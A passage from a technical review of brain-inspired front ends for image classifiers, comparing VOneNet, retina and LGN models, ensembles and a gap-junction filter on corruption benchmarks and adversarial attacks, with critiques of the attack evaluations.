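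The front end gained 6.7 points on noise, 0.2 on blur and 2.7 on digital corruptions, but lost 3.5 on weather. The reported averages add up only if brightness is counted as a digital corruption rather than weather. With the same grouping, the 2020 results are gains of 6.0 points on noise, 1.9 on blur and 2.3 on digital corruptions, and a loss of 6.1 on weather.

The gain on blur and the loss on weather are both smaller than in 2020, as expected from the ablations. Finer filters should hurt on blur and help in fog, and a longer time window makes the noise weaker relative to the response. But the experiment changed all three settings together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Marques also worked on the original VOneNet, so the retest is useful but not an independent replication.

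Piper and colleagues then trained both networks with PRIME, a method that applies random transformations to the training images. PRIME raised ResNet50's accuracy on corruptions to 52.6 percent. Adding the VOneBlock raised it to 53.4 percent, a gain of 0.8 points, which is about half the gain with ordinary training. Anyone who can use this kind of training therefore has little reason to add a VOneBlock for corruptions alone. The VOneBlock still helped greatly against attacks, raising average accuracy from 14.3 to 28.7 percent over 12 attacks that included larger radii than the original benchmark.

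In a model whose front end had added retinal stages, averaging the final outputs of several noisy passes over the same image slightly improved accuracy on corrupted images. Averaging just after the front end, which removes more of the noise before the back end receives it, generally lowered accuracy. A back end trained with noise evidently works less well when most of that noise is removed, so recovering the accuracy lost on fog may require retraining.

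### Eight front ends on Tiny ImageNet

Because each version of the front end has different strengths, Baidya and colleagues tried combining them. They trained eight versions of VOneResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet and tested them on Tiny ImageNet-C. The table averages their results, in percent, within each category of corruption and over all 15 types.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 types |
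|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 23.2 |
| Standard VOneResNet18 | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| Half the noise | 54.4 | 28.1 | 19.6 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 25.1 |
| No noise | 56.0 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Filters below 2 cycles per degree | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 | 27.3 |
| Filters from 2 to 5.6 | 49.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
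| Filters above 5.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Simple cells only | 52.8 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
| Complex cells only | 47.9 | 24.3 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 19.2 |

The standard front end raises accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C by an average of 1.4 percentage points, similar to the 1.2 points on ImageNet-C. The relative gains are 5.9 and 3.2 percent, respectively. The relative gain is larger on Tiny ImageNet-C mainly because ResNet18's accuracy is so low without the front end.

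The results for cell types also agree in direction with those from 2020. Using only simple cells raises average accuracy by 1.8 points on Tiny ImageNet-C and 0.6 on ImageNet-C, while using only complex cells lowers it by 5.4 and 4.8 points, respectively. The version with only simple cells beats the standard front end on all 15 corruption types in Tiny ImageNet-C, but does worse on the four types in ImageNet-C where the noise layer helps. Baidya and colleagues don't report how much the results for individual versions vary between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

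The noise layer's average effect differs between the two benchmarks. It raises accuracy on pixel noise by about 5 points on Tiny ImageNet-C but lowers it by about 2 points on ImageNet-C, which is within the variation between runs. It still lowers accuracy on fog by 4.7 points and on contrast by 3.0 points. Halving the noise's standard deviation gives better average accuracy than using the full noise or none.

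The choice of filters matters most. On Tiny ImageNet, the version with filters from 2 to 5.6 cycles per degree averages 30.0 percent accuracy on corrupted images, 5.5 points more than the standard version. On ImageNet-C, the same range of filters was 0.7 points worse than the standard VOneResNet50. The improvement on Tiny ImageNet probably comes from leaving out very fine filters. The standard version there has filters up to 11.2 cycles per degree, where one cycle covers fewer than three pixels, while the original VOneNet has none above 5.6.

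The version with only coarse filters keeps 86 percent of its clean accuracy on blurred images, compared with 30 percent for ResNet18. But it also has the lowest clean accuracy of any version, 39.0 percent.

### Combining the eight networks

An ensemble combines several networks into one classifier. Baidya and colleagues averaged the scores their eight versions gave each label and chose the label with the highest average. To check whether the variety of front ends mattered, they also made one ensemble from eight copies of the standard VOneResNet18 and another from eight copies of ResNet18, with each copy given a different random starting point.

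| Classifier | Clean images (%) | Common corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet18 | 58.9 | 23.2 |
| Eight ResNet18s | 62.9 | 25.3 |
| Eight standard VOneResNet18s | 56.8 | 27.9 |
| Eight different VOneResNet18s | 59.3 | 31.0 |

Baidya and colleagues report that the ensemble of different versions improves accuracy on corrupted images by 38 percent over ResNet18. Accuracy rises from 23.2 to 31.0 percent, a gain of 7.8 percentage points, or about 34 percent in relative terms. The published figure is close to the average of the relative gains in the four corruption categories. That average gives extra weight to noise, where the gain is largest, because the noise category has three corruption types and the others have four.

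Variety among the front ends seems to help. Individually, the eight versions average 24.9 percent accuracy on corrupted images, barely more than the standard version's 24.5, yet together they beat the ensemble of standard copies by about 3 points. But one version, with filters from 2 to 5.6 cycles per degree, reaches 30.0 percent alone. The mixed ensemble improves on it mainly on clean images, where accuracy is 10 points higher. An ensemble of eight copies of this best version would have been a harder comparison, and might have done better on corrupted images than the mixed ensemble.

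Combining the eight versions into an ensemble does not fix the weakness on low contrast. The ensemble scores 8.3 percent on contrast, compared with 10.5 percent for a single ResNet18, and only ties with ResNet18 on fog. This is because all eight versions individually do worse than ResNet18 on both corruptions.

Baidya and colleagues also compared the ensemble with a network trained with Gaussian noise added to half of its training images. The noise improved accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 11 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images by 6 percent. The ensemble did better in every category, but it runs eight networks for each image instead of one.

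Distillation avoids running the whole ensemble by training a single network to predict both the correct label and the probabilities the ensemble assigns to all the labels. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.1 points in a VOneResNet18 without noise, by 0.4 points in the standard version with noise, and hardly at all in an ordinary ResNet18. The noise may prevent the standard version from matching the ensemble's probabilities closely.

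The distilled network without noise averages 26.3 percent accuracy on corrupted images, which Baidya and colleagues report as a 13 percent relative gain over ResNet18. It matches ResNet18 on contrast, does better on the other 14 corruption types, and loses only 1.1 points on clean images. Every other single network in the study does worse than ResNet18 on at least one corruption type. The distilled network would probably resist adversarial attacks poorly because it lacks the noise layer, but the study did not test this.

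### Fixed filters and unfamiliar styles

Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, made several networks more tolerant of pixel noise by adding fixed banks of biologically inspired filters, especially Gabor filters. This agrees with the roughly 8-point gain that V1 features without noise produce on the ImageNet-C noise types.

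Evans and colleagues also report an improvement of about 20 to 35 percent on test sets unlike the training images. They suggest that fixed filters discourage the network from relying on shortcuts such as texture. These test sets contain unfamiliar kinds of image rather than corrupted photographs, so the improvement is not comparable with a gain on ImageNet-C.

*Making neural networks more neural* (Freeman, 2026) describes a similar result by Kang and colleagues, who fixed the receptive fields in a network's first layer. After training on photographs, the network also performed well on sketches, unlike conventional networks. The VOneBlock does not reliably provide this benefit. Piper and colleagues found that it raised ResNet50's accuracy from 20.9 to 30.5 percent on photographs converted to colored-pencil drawings, but left it at about 23 percent on real black-and-white sketches.

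### Training on blurred images

A V1 front end might also help a network learn more from corrupted training images. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) tested this idea with blur in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. They trained AlexNet on photographs in 16 categories, either with sharp images only or with half of the images blurred. The mixed training made the network about as tolerant of blur as people are, but not humanlike in other ways, such as recognizing objects from their overall shape.

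Yoshihara and colleagues suspected that AlexNet's first layer lacked the range of coarse and fine filters found in human vision, so they replaced it with a VOneBlock and repeated the training. The results were very similar with and without the VOneBlock, both on blurred images and on tests of shape recognition. Similarly, on ImageNet-C, the front end changed accuracy on defocus, motion and zoom blur by no more than one point.

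The researchers then compared each layer's responses to sharp and blurred versions of the same image. In the ordinary AlexNet, mixed training raised the correlation in the first layer from 0.76 to 0.84, partly because the layer learned coarser filters. The VOneBlock's filters are fixed, so its correlation stayed the same, but the correlation in the later layers rose. The back end can therefore learn to tolerate blur from suitable training images, whether or not the first layer is a model of V1.

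## Adding the retina and thalamus before V1

The Gabor filters in a VOneNet work directly on pixel values, but V1 in a primate receives signals that the retina and thalamus have already processed. Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass signals to retinal ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve. From there, the main route to V1 runs through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus.

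Cells in the retina and thalamus compare light at the center of their receptive fields with light in a wider surround. Some respond to a bright center with a dark surround, and others to the opposite. The cells also adapt to light, so their responses depend on a point's brightness relative to the average. As a result, a scene produces similar signals at noon and at dusk. Contrast gain control makes cells less sensitive where contrast is high, which compresses the range of their responses.

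The VOneBlock has none of these processes. Light adaptation and contrast gain control look especially promising for fog and low contrast, the corruptions on which VOneResNet50 loses the most accuracy.

### The RetinaBlock

In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques built a fixed model of the retina and LGN called the RetinaBlock. It has separate pathways for midget ganglion cells, which carry color and fine detail, and parasol ganglion cells, which are insensitive to color and respond best to coarser patterns.

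Both pathways begin with light adaptation:

$$x_{LA}=\frac{x-x*w_{LA}}{x*w_{LA}}$$

Here x is the image, w_LA is a bell-shaped window and ∗ is filtering, so x∗w_LA is the average brightness around each pixel. A pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.2 where the average is 0.5. If the light dims by half, the pixel is 0.3 and the average is 0.25, but the result is still 0.2. The window is 85 pixels wide, wider than a 64-pixel Tiny ImageNet image, so the average covers much of the scene.

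The next step models the center and surround as the difference between a narrow bell curve and a broad one:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\right)-k\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

The radii of the center and surround are r_c and r_s, and k is the strength of the surround relative to the center. The settings are median measurements from Lisa Croner and Ehud Kaplan's 1995 study of primate ganglion cells. With these settings, the midget cells respond best to 4.2 cycles per degree and the parasol cells to 1.0.

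The midget pathway has three channels, which compare red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow. The parasol pathway has one channel, which carries no color information. When a VOneBlock follows a RetinaBlock, each of its Gabor filters receives one of these four channels instead of red, green or blue, so a single filter can respond to an edge between red and green.

Only the parasol pathway has the last step, contrast normalization:

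$$x_{CN}=\frac{x_{DoG}}{0.3+\sqrt{x_{DoG}^2*w_{CN}}}$$

This step divides each response from the previous step, x_DoG, by a constant plus the typical size of nearby responses. With a constant of 0.3, if a response and its neighbors are all at 0.1, the output is 0.25. If contrast rises eightfold, they are all at 0.8 and the output is 0.73, only about three times as large.

A RetinaNet consists of the RetinaBlock followed by a trained back end. An EVNet (Early Vision Network) adds a VOneBlock between the two. The researchers left out the VOneBlock's noise layer, added no noise to the RetinaBlock, and ran no adversarial attacks.

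### Results on Tiny ImageNet

The researchers trained four copies of each network. The table averages their published accuracies, in percent, over groups of corruption types.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather and digital | All 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.0 | 21.5 | 16.9 | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| VOneResNet18 | 57.4 | 25.3 | 17.5 | 27.4 | 24.3 |
| RetinaResNet18 | 57.6 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 24.7 |
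| EVResNet18 | 55.7 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 29.3 | 26.0 |
| VGG16 | 45.1 | 19.6 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 |
| VOneVGG16 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| RetinaVGG16 | 43.7 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| EVVGG16 | 43.6 | 22.8 | 15.6 | 21.8 | 20.4 |

The RetinaBlock alone adds 2.7 points on corrupted images with ResNet18 and 2.3 with VGG16, while the VOneBlock alone adds 2.3 and 0.5. Once the RetinaBlock is in place, the VOneBlock adds another 1.3 points to either network.

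Using both blocks adds 3.9 points to ResNet18, less than the 5.0 expected from summing their separate gains, so their benefits partly overlap in that network. VGG16 gains 3.6 points, more than the expected 2.9, so there the blocks reinforce each other slightly.

Accuracy on fog rises from 20.7 to 25.3 percent in EVResNet18 and from 14.0 to 17.3 percent in EVVGG16. The results for contrast are less clear because the published columns for brightness and contrast are probably swapped. As published, ResNet18 scores only 9.3 percent on brightness, normally a mild corruption, and 24.1 percent on contrast. If the columns are swapped, the EVNets gained less than two points on contrast, a small gain for a front end with a contrast-normalization stage.

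### The 2025 version

Since the noise layer causes most of VOneNet's loss on fog, a fairer test of the new stages should include noise too. In 2025, Piper and colleagues added noise to both parts of the front end and tested it on full-size ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 back end. They also redesigned the RetinaBlock and renamed it the SubcorticalBlock. Its two pathways now represent the P cells and M cells of the LGN, which receive signals from midget and parasol cells respectively.

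Light adaptation now uses the average brightness of the whole image, x̄:

$$x_{LA}=\frac{x^{\gamma}}{x^{\gamma}+\bar{x}^{\gamma}}-\frac{1}{2}$$

A pixel of average brightness gives an output of zero, and all outputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The exponent γ sets how steeply the output changes around the average. The researchers first used a local average, but when they fitted the model to data on LGN cells, the averaging window kept growing to nearly the size of the image.

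Contrast normalization now applies to both pathways, with an adjustable constant and an exponent on the whole denominator. A computer search chose most of the settings by comparing the block's responses to moving stripes with six average properties of real LGN cells. It minimized

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left[\log_2\left(\frac{\text{model value}_i}{\text{measured value}_i}\right)\right]^2$$

so a property at half or double its measured value adds 1 to the total. The match is uneven. The center of a model P cell has a radius of 0.041 degrees, compared with 0.042 in real cells. But the area over which a larger pattern keeps increasing the response has a radius of only 0.094 degrees, compared with 0.236.

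The noise in each block is based on measurements from the matching stage of the visual system. Spike counts in the LGN vary less than a Poisson process predicts, so the SubcorticalBlock adds less noise than a Poisson process would. The VOneBlock then adds enough noise to make the total variance at its output equal the mean, as in a VOneNet.

### Attacks, corruptions and unfamiliar styles

The table compares the new EVResNet50 with the researchers' modified VOneResNet50 and other networks. The attack column averages scores on 12 PGD attacks, including several so strong that every network scores close to zero. The style column averages scores on five collections that include cartoons, drawings, sketches and paintings. The overall score is the mean of the attack, corruption and style columns. PRIME, described in the previous section, trains networks on randomly transformed images.

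| Network | Clean (%) | Attacks (%) | Corruptions (%) | Styles (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 8.3 | 38.8 | 33.4 | 26.8 |
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 34.5 |
| EVResNet50 | 70.4 | 28.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 34.4 |
| ResNet50 with PRIME | 76.0 | 14.3 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 36.5 |
| VOneResNet50 with PRIME | 74.0 | 28.7 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 42.1 |
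| EVResNet50 with PRIME | 72.0 | 30.7 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 42.7 |

The abstract reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points in the overall score over ResNet50. The VOneBlock alone provides 7.7 of those points, and the SubcorticalBlock adds the other 1.6. Each block lowers accuracy on clean images by about 2.5 points, so the SubcorticalBlock provides a much smaller gain for a similar loss.

The SubcorticalBlock helps most at the middle attack radii. It raises accuracy from 30.4 to 38.8 percent at 1/255 in L-infinity, from 42.3 to 48.0 at 0.6 in L2, and from 37.3 to 44.5 at 160 in L1. It makes almost no difference at the smallest radii, and at the standard 4/255 it raises accuracy only from 1.2 to 3.0 percent.

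All of these attacks were versions of PGD that passed gradients through both blocks. Raising the number of noise samples per step from 10 to 64 hardly lowered accuracy in a test on 500 images. But the attack used the same small steps as the original VOneNet benchmark, and larger steps had worked better in earlier tuning. The researchers also report no gradient-free attacks.

The SubcorticalBlock raises accuracy on corrupted images by 3.7 points for noise, 2.7 for blur and 1.3 for digital corruptions. It lowers accuracy on weather corruptions from 32.6 to 30.6 percent, further below ResNet50's 36.1, even though it includes the stages that seemed most likely to help with fog.

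The gains on unfamiliar styles are also uneven. EVResNet50 scores 3.4 points higher than VOneResNet50 on colored-pencil drawings and 1.6 points higher on cartoons, but less than one point higher on a mixed collection of artistic renditions. It does slightly worse on black-and-white sketches and on photographs with painted textures.

### What each stage contributes

To find out which parts matter, Piper and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the network twice. The attack column here covers only the six attacks of the original VOneNet benchmark, so its values are higher than in the previous table.

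| Network | Clean (%) | Attacks (%) | Corruptions (%) | Styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 33.4 |
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| EVResNet50 | 70.5 | 53.8 | 41.9 | 38.1 |
| No subcortical noise | 72.6 | 48.5 | 41.9 | 37.4 |
| No VOneBlock | 71.6 | 51.8 | 42.7 | 38.2 |
| No P cells | 60.7 | 46.7 | 34.9 | 33.6 |
| No M cells | 70.3 | 54.0 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
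| No light adaptation | 69.8 | 55.1 | 40.4 | 37.4 |
| No contrast normalization | 70.7 | 53.5 | 41.7 | 38.0 |

The VOneBlock matters surprisingly little once the SubcorticalBlock is in place. Removing the VOneBlock lowers accuracy under attack by 2.0 points but raises it on clean and corrupted images. The remaining model has no fixed Gabor filters or complex cells, yet it slightly outperforms VOneResNet50 under attack and beats it by 2.3 points on corrupted images.

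Each block's measured gain therefore depends on which one is added first. Starting from ResNet50, the VOneBlock adds 34.1 points under attack, and the SubcorticalBlock then adds 3.3. In the opposite order, the SubcorticalBlock adds 35.4 points and the VOneBlock adds 2.0. The two blocks provide mostly the same protection, and the SubcorticalBlock can provide it without a model of V1.

The SubcorticalBlock's extra protection against attacks comes from its noise. Without that noise, EVResNet50 scores 48.5 percent under attack, two points below VOneResNet50. The researchers increased the V1 noise to keep the total variance the same, so the loss reflects where the noise enters, not just how much there is. On corrupted images, removing the subcortical noise doesn't change the average score, so the 1.5-point gain over VOneResNet50 must come from the filters and normalization.

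Noise added earlier may work better because later layers cannot average it away as easily. The SubcorticalBlock has only four channels, and many Gabor filters receive the same noisy values, so the filters' errors are correlated. This explanation is a conjecture, but Stalder and colleagues also found that noise worked better before their bilateral filters than after them.

Noise also helps explain the poor results on weather corruptions. Removing the subcortical noise raises accuracy from 30.6 to 32.2 percent, while removing light adaptation lowers it to 29.2. Light adaptation seems to help, but the noise lowers accuracy slightly more than light adaptation raises it.

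Contrast normalization has almost no effect on robustness, possibly because it is weak in the P cells. These cells carry color and fine detail, and removing them causes by far the largest loss on clean images. The search chose settings that make them nearly linear. In a region of uniform texture, raising the filter responses fourfold, from 0.1 to 0.4, would increase a P cell's output by a factor of 3.1, compared with 2.25 for an M cell. The comparison also does not completely isolate the effect of contrast normalization, because training became unstable without it and the researchers had to modify light adaptation as well.

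### More like V1, but no more robust

Piper and colleagues also measured how closely each front end matched 22 properties of real V1 neurons, such as preferred orientation and receptive-field size. The average score rose from 0.754 for VOneResNet50 to 0.826 for EVResNet50. Most of the improvement came from receptive-field size and surround suppression, in which a neuron responds less when a pattern extends beyond its receptive field. EVResNet50 explained slightly less of the variance in recorded V1 responses than VOneResNet50 did, 36.4 percent compared with 37.5 percent.

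Nearly all of the improvement depends on parts that barely affect robustness. Removing the M cells lowers the score to 0.763 and removing contrast normalization lowers it to 0.768, but accuracy under attack and on corruptions stays almost the same. Removing the P cells raises the score to 0.845 but lowers every robustness average. Within this family of models, a closer match to V1 and greater robustness therefore have different causes.

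The same is true of shape bias, which measures how often a network classifies an image by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a cat with an elephant's skin. People rely mostly on shape. Shape bias rises from 18.8 percent in ResNet50 to 31.6 percent in VOneResNet50 and 48.9 percent in EVResNet50. Without P cells, EVResNet50 reaches 77.8 percent, but this is its least robust version.

### PRIME and other back ends

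With PRIME training, EVResNet50's overall score is 6.2 points higher than ResNet50's, with 5.6 points coming from the VOneBlock and 0.6 from the SubcorticalBlock. The SubcorticalBlock still adds 2.0 points under attack, but it no longer helps on corruptions or unfamiliar styles, and it lowers clean accuracy by another 2.0 points. PRIME training evidently already provides the benefit on corrupted images that the SubcorticalBlock's filters would otherwise add.

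The complete front end also works with EfficientNet-B0 and with CORnet-Z, a small network whose layers correspond to visual areas of the brain. On the six original attacks, accuracy rises from 20.9 to 45.6 percent in EfficientNet-B0 and from 17.6 to 31.1 percent in CORnet-Z. On corrupted images, it rises by 3.8 and 3.3 points. Accuracy on clean images falls by 6.7 and 8.5 points, a larger drop than for ResNet50. The researchers did not report results for these networks with a VOneBlock alone, so it is unclear how much each of the two blocks contributes to the gains.

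### A filter based on gap junctions

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modeled an even earlier part of the visual system. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighboring cells, and in the retina they link the light-sensitive cells. The researchers built a grid with one model cell per pixel, called the G-filter, and placed it before an otherwise ordinary network. The voltage V of each cell follows

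$$c_m\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_L(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g_{gap}(V_j-V_i)+I_i$$

The first term on the right lets the voltage leak back to its resting level E_L. The second makes current flow between a cell and its neighbors j until their voltages are equal. The last is a pulse of current that depends on the pixel's brightness. The constants c_m, g_L and g_gap set how slowly the voltage changes, how fast it leaks, and how strongly neighbors are connected. The filter simulates 300 milliseconds, takes the largest absolute voltage of each cell, and rescales the results to between 0 and 1.

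The filter mainly blurs the image. The researchers analyze two junction strengths in detail. At the stronger one, 5 nanosiemens, and with their leak of 1.4, a steady checkerboard of single pixels would change the voltages only about 3 percent as much as uniform light of the same strength. An attack that relies on fine pixel patterns would therefore lose most of its effect in the filter.

The researchers tested the filter with three networks on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. The one-step attack, FGSM, changed each pixel by 0.015. PGD took 30 steps with an L-infinity radius of 0.03, close to 8/255. In the last two columns, the training images also contained salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

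| Network with G-filter | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | FGSM, noisy training (%) | PGD, noisy training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 75.7 | 83.1 |
| VGG19 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Inception V3 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 79.4 | 85.0 |

These figures look far better than anything a VOneBlock achieves at this radius, but the attacks did not take gradients through the filter. The researchers built each attack on the trained network alone and only then passed the altered image through the filter, so the attacks could not compensate for the blur. One sign of this problem is that, after noisy training, ResNet50 and Inception V3 do better under PGD than under FGSM. PGD used thirty steps and twice the radius, so it should do more damage than FGSM's single step if the gradients point in a useful direction.

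Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as an equivalent recurrent network, which let gradients pass through it. The gain in robustness disappeared under both FGSM and PGD. They conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient, and suggest that this may benefit the visual system, since the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But a white-box attacker needs no such feedback. The results show protection only against an attacker who ignores the filter.
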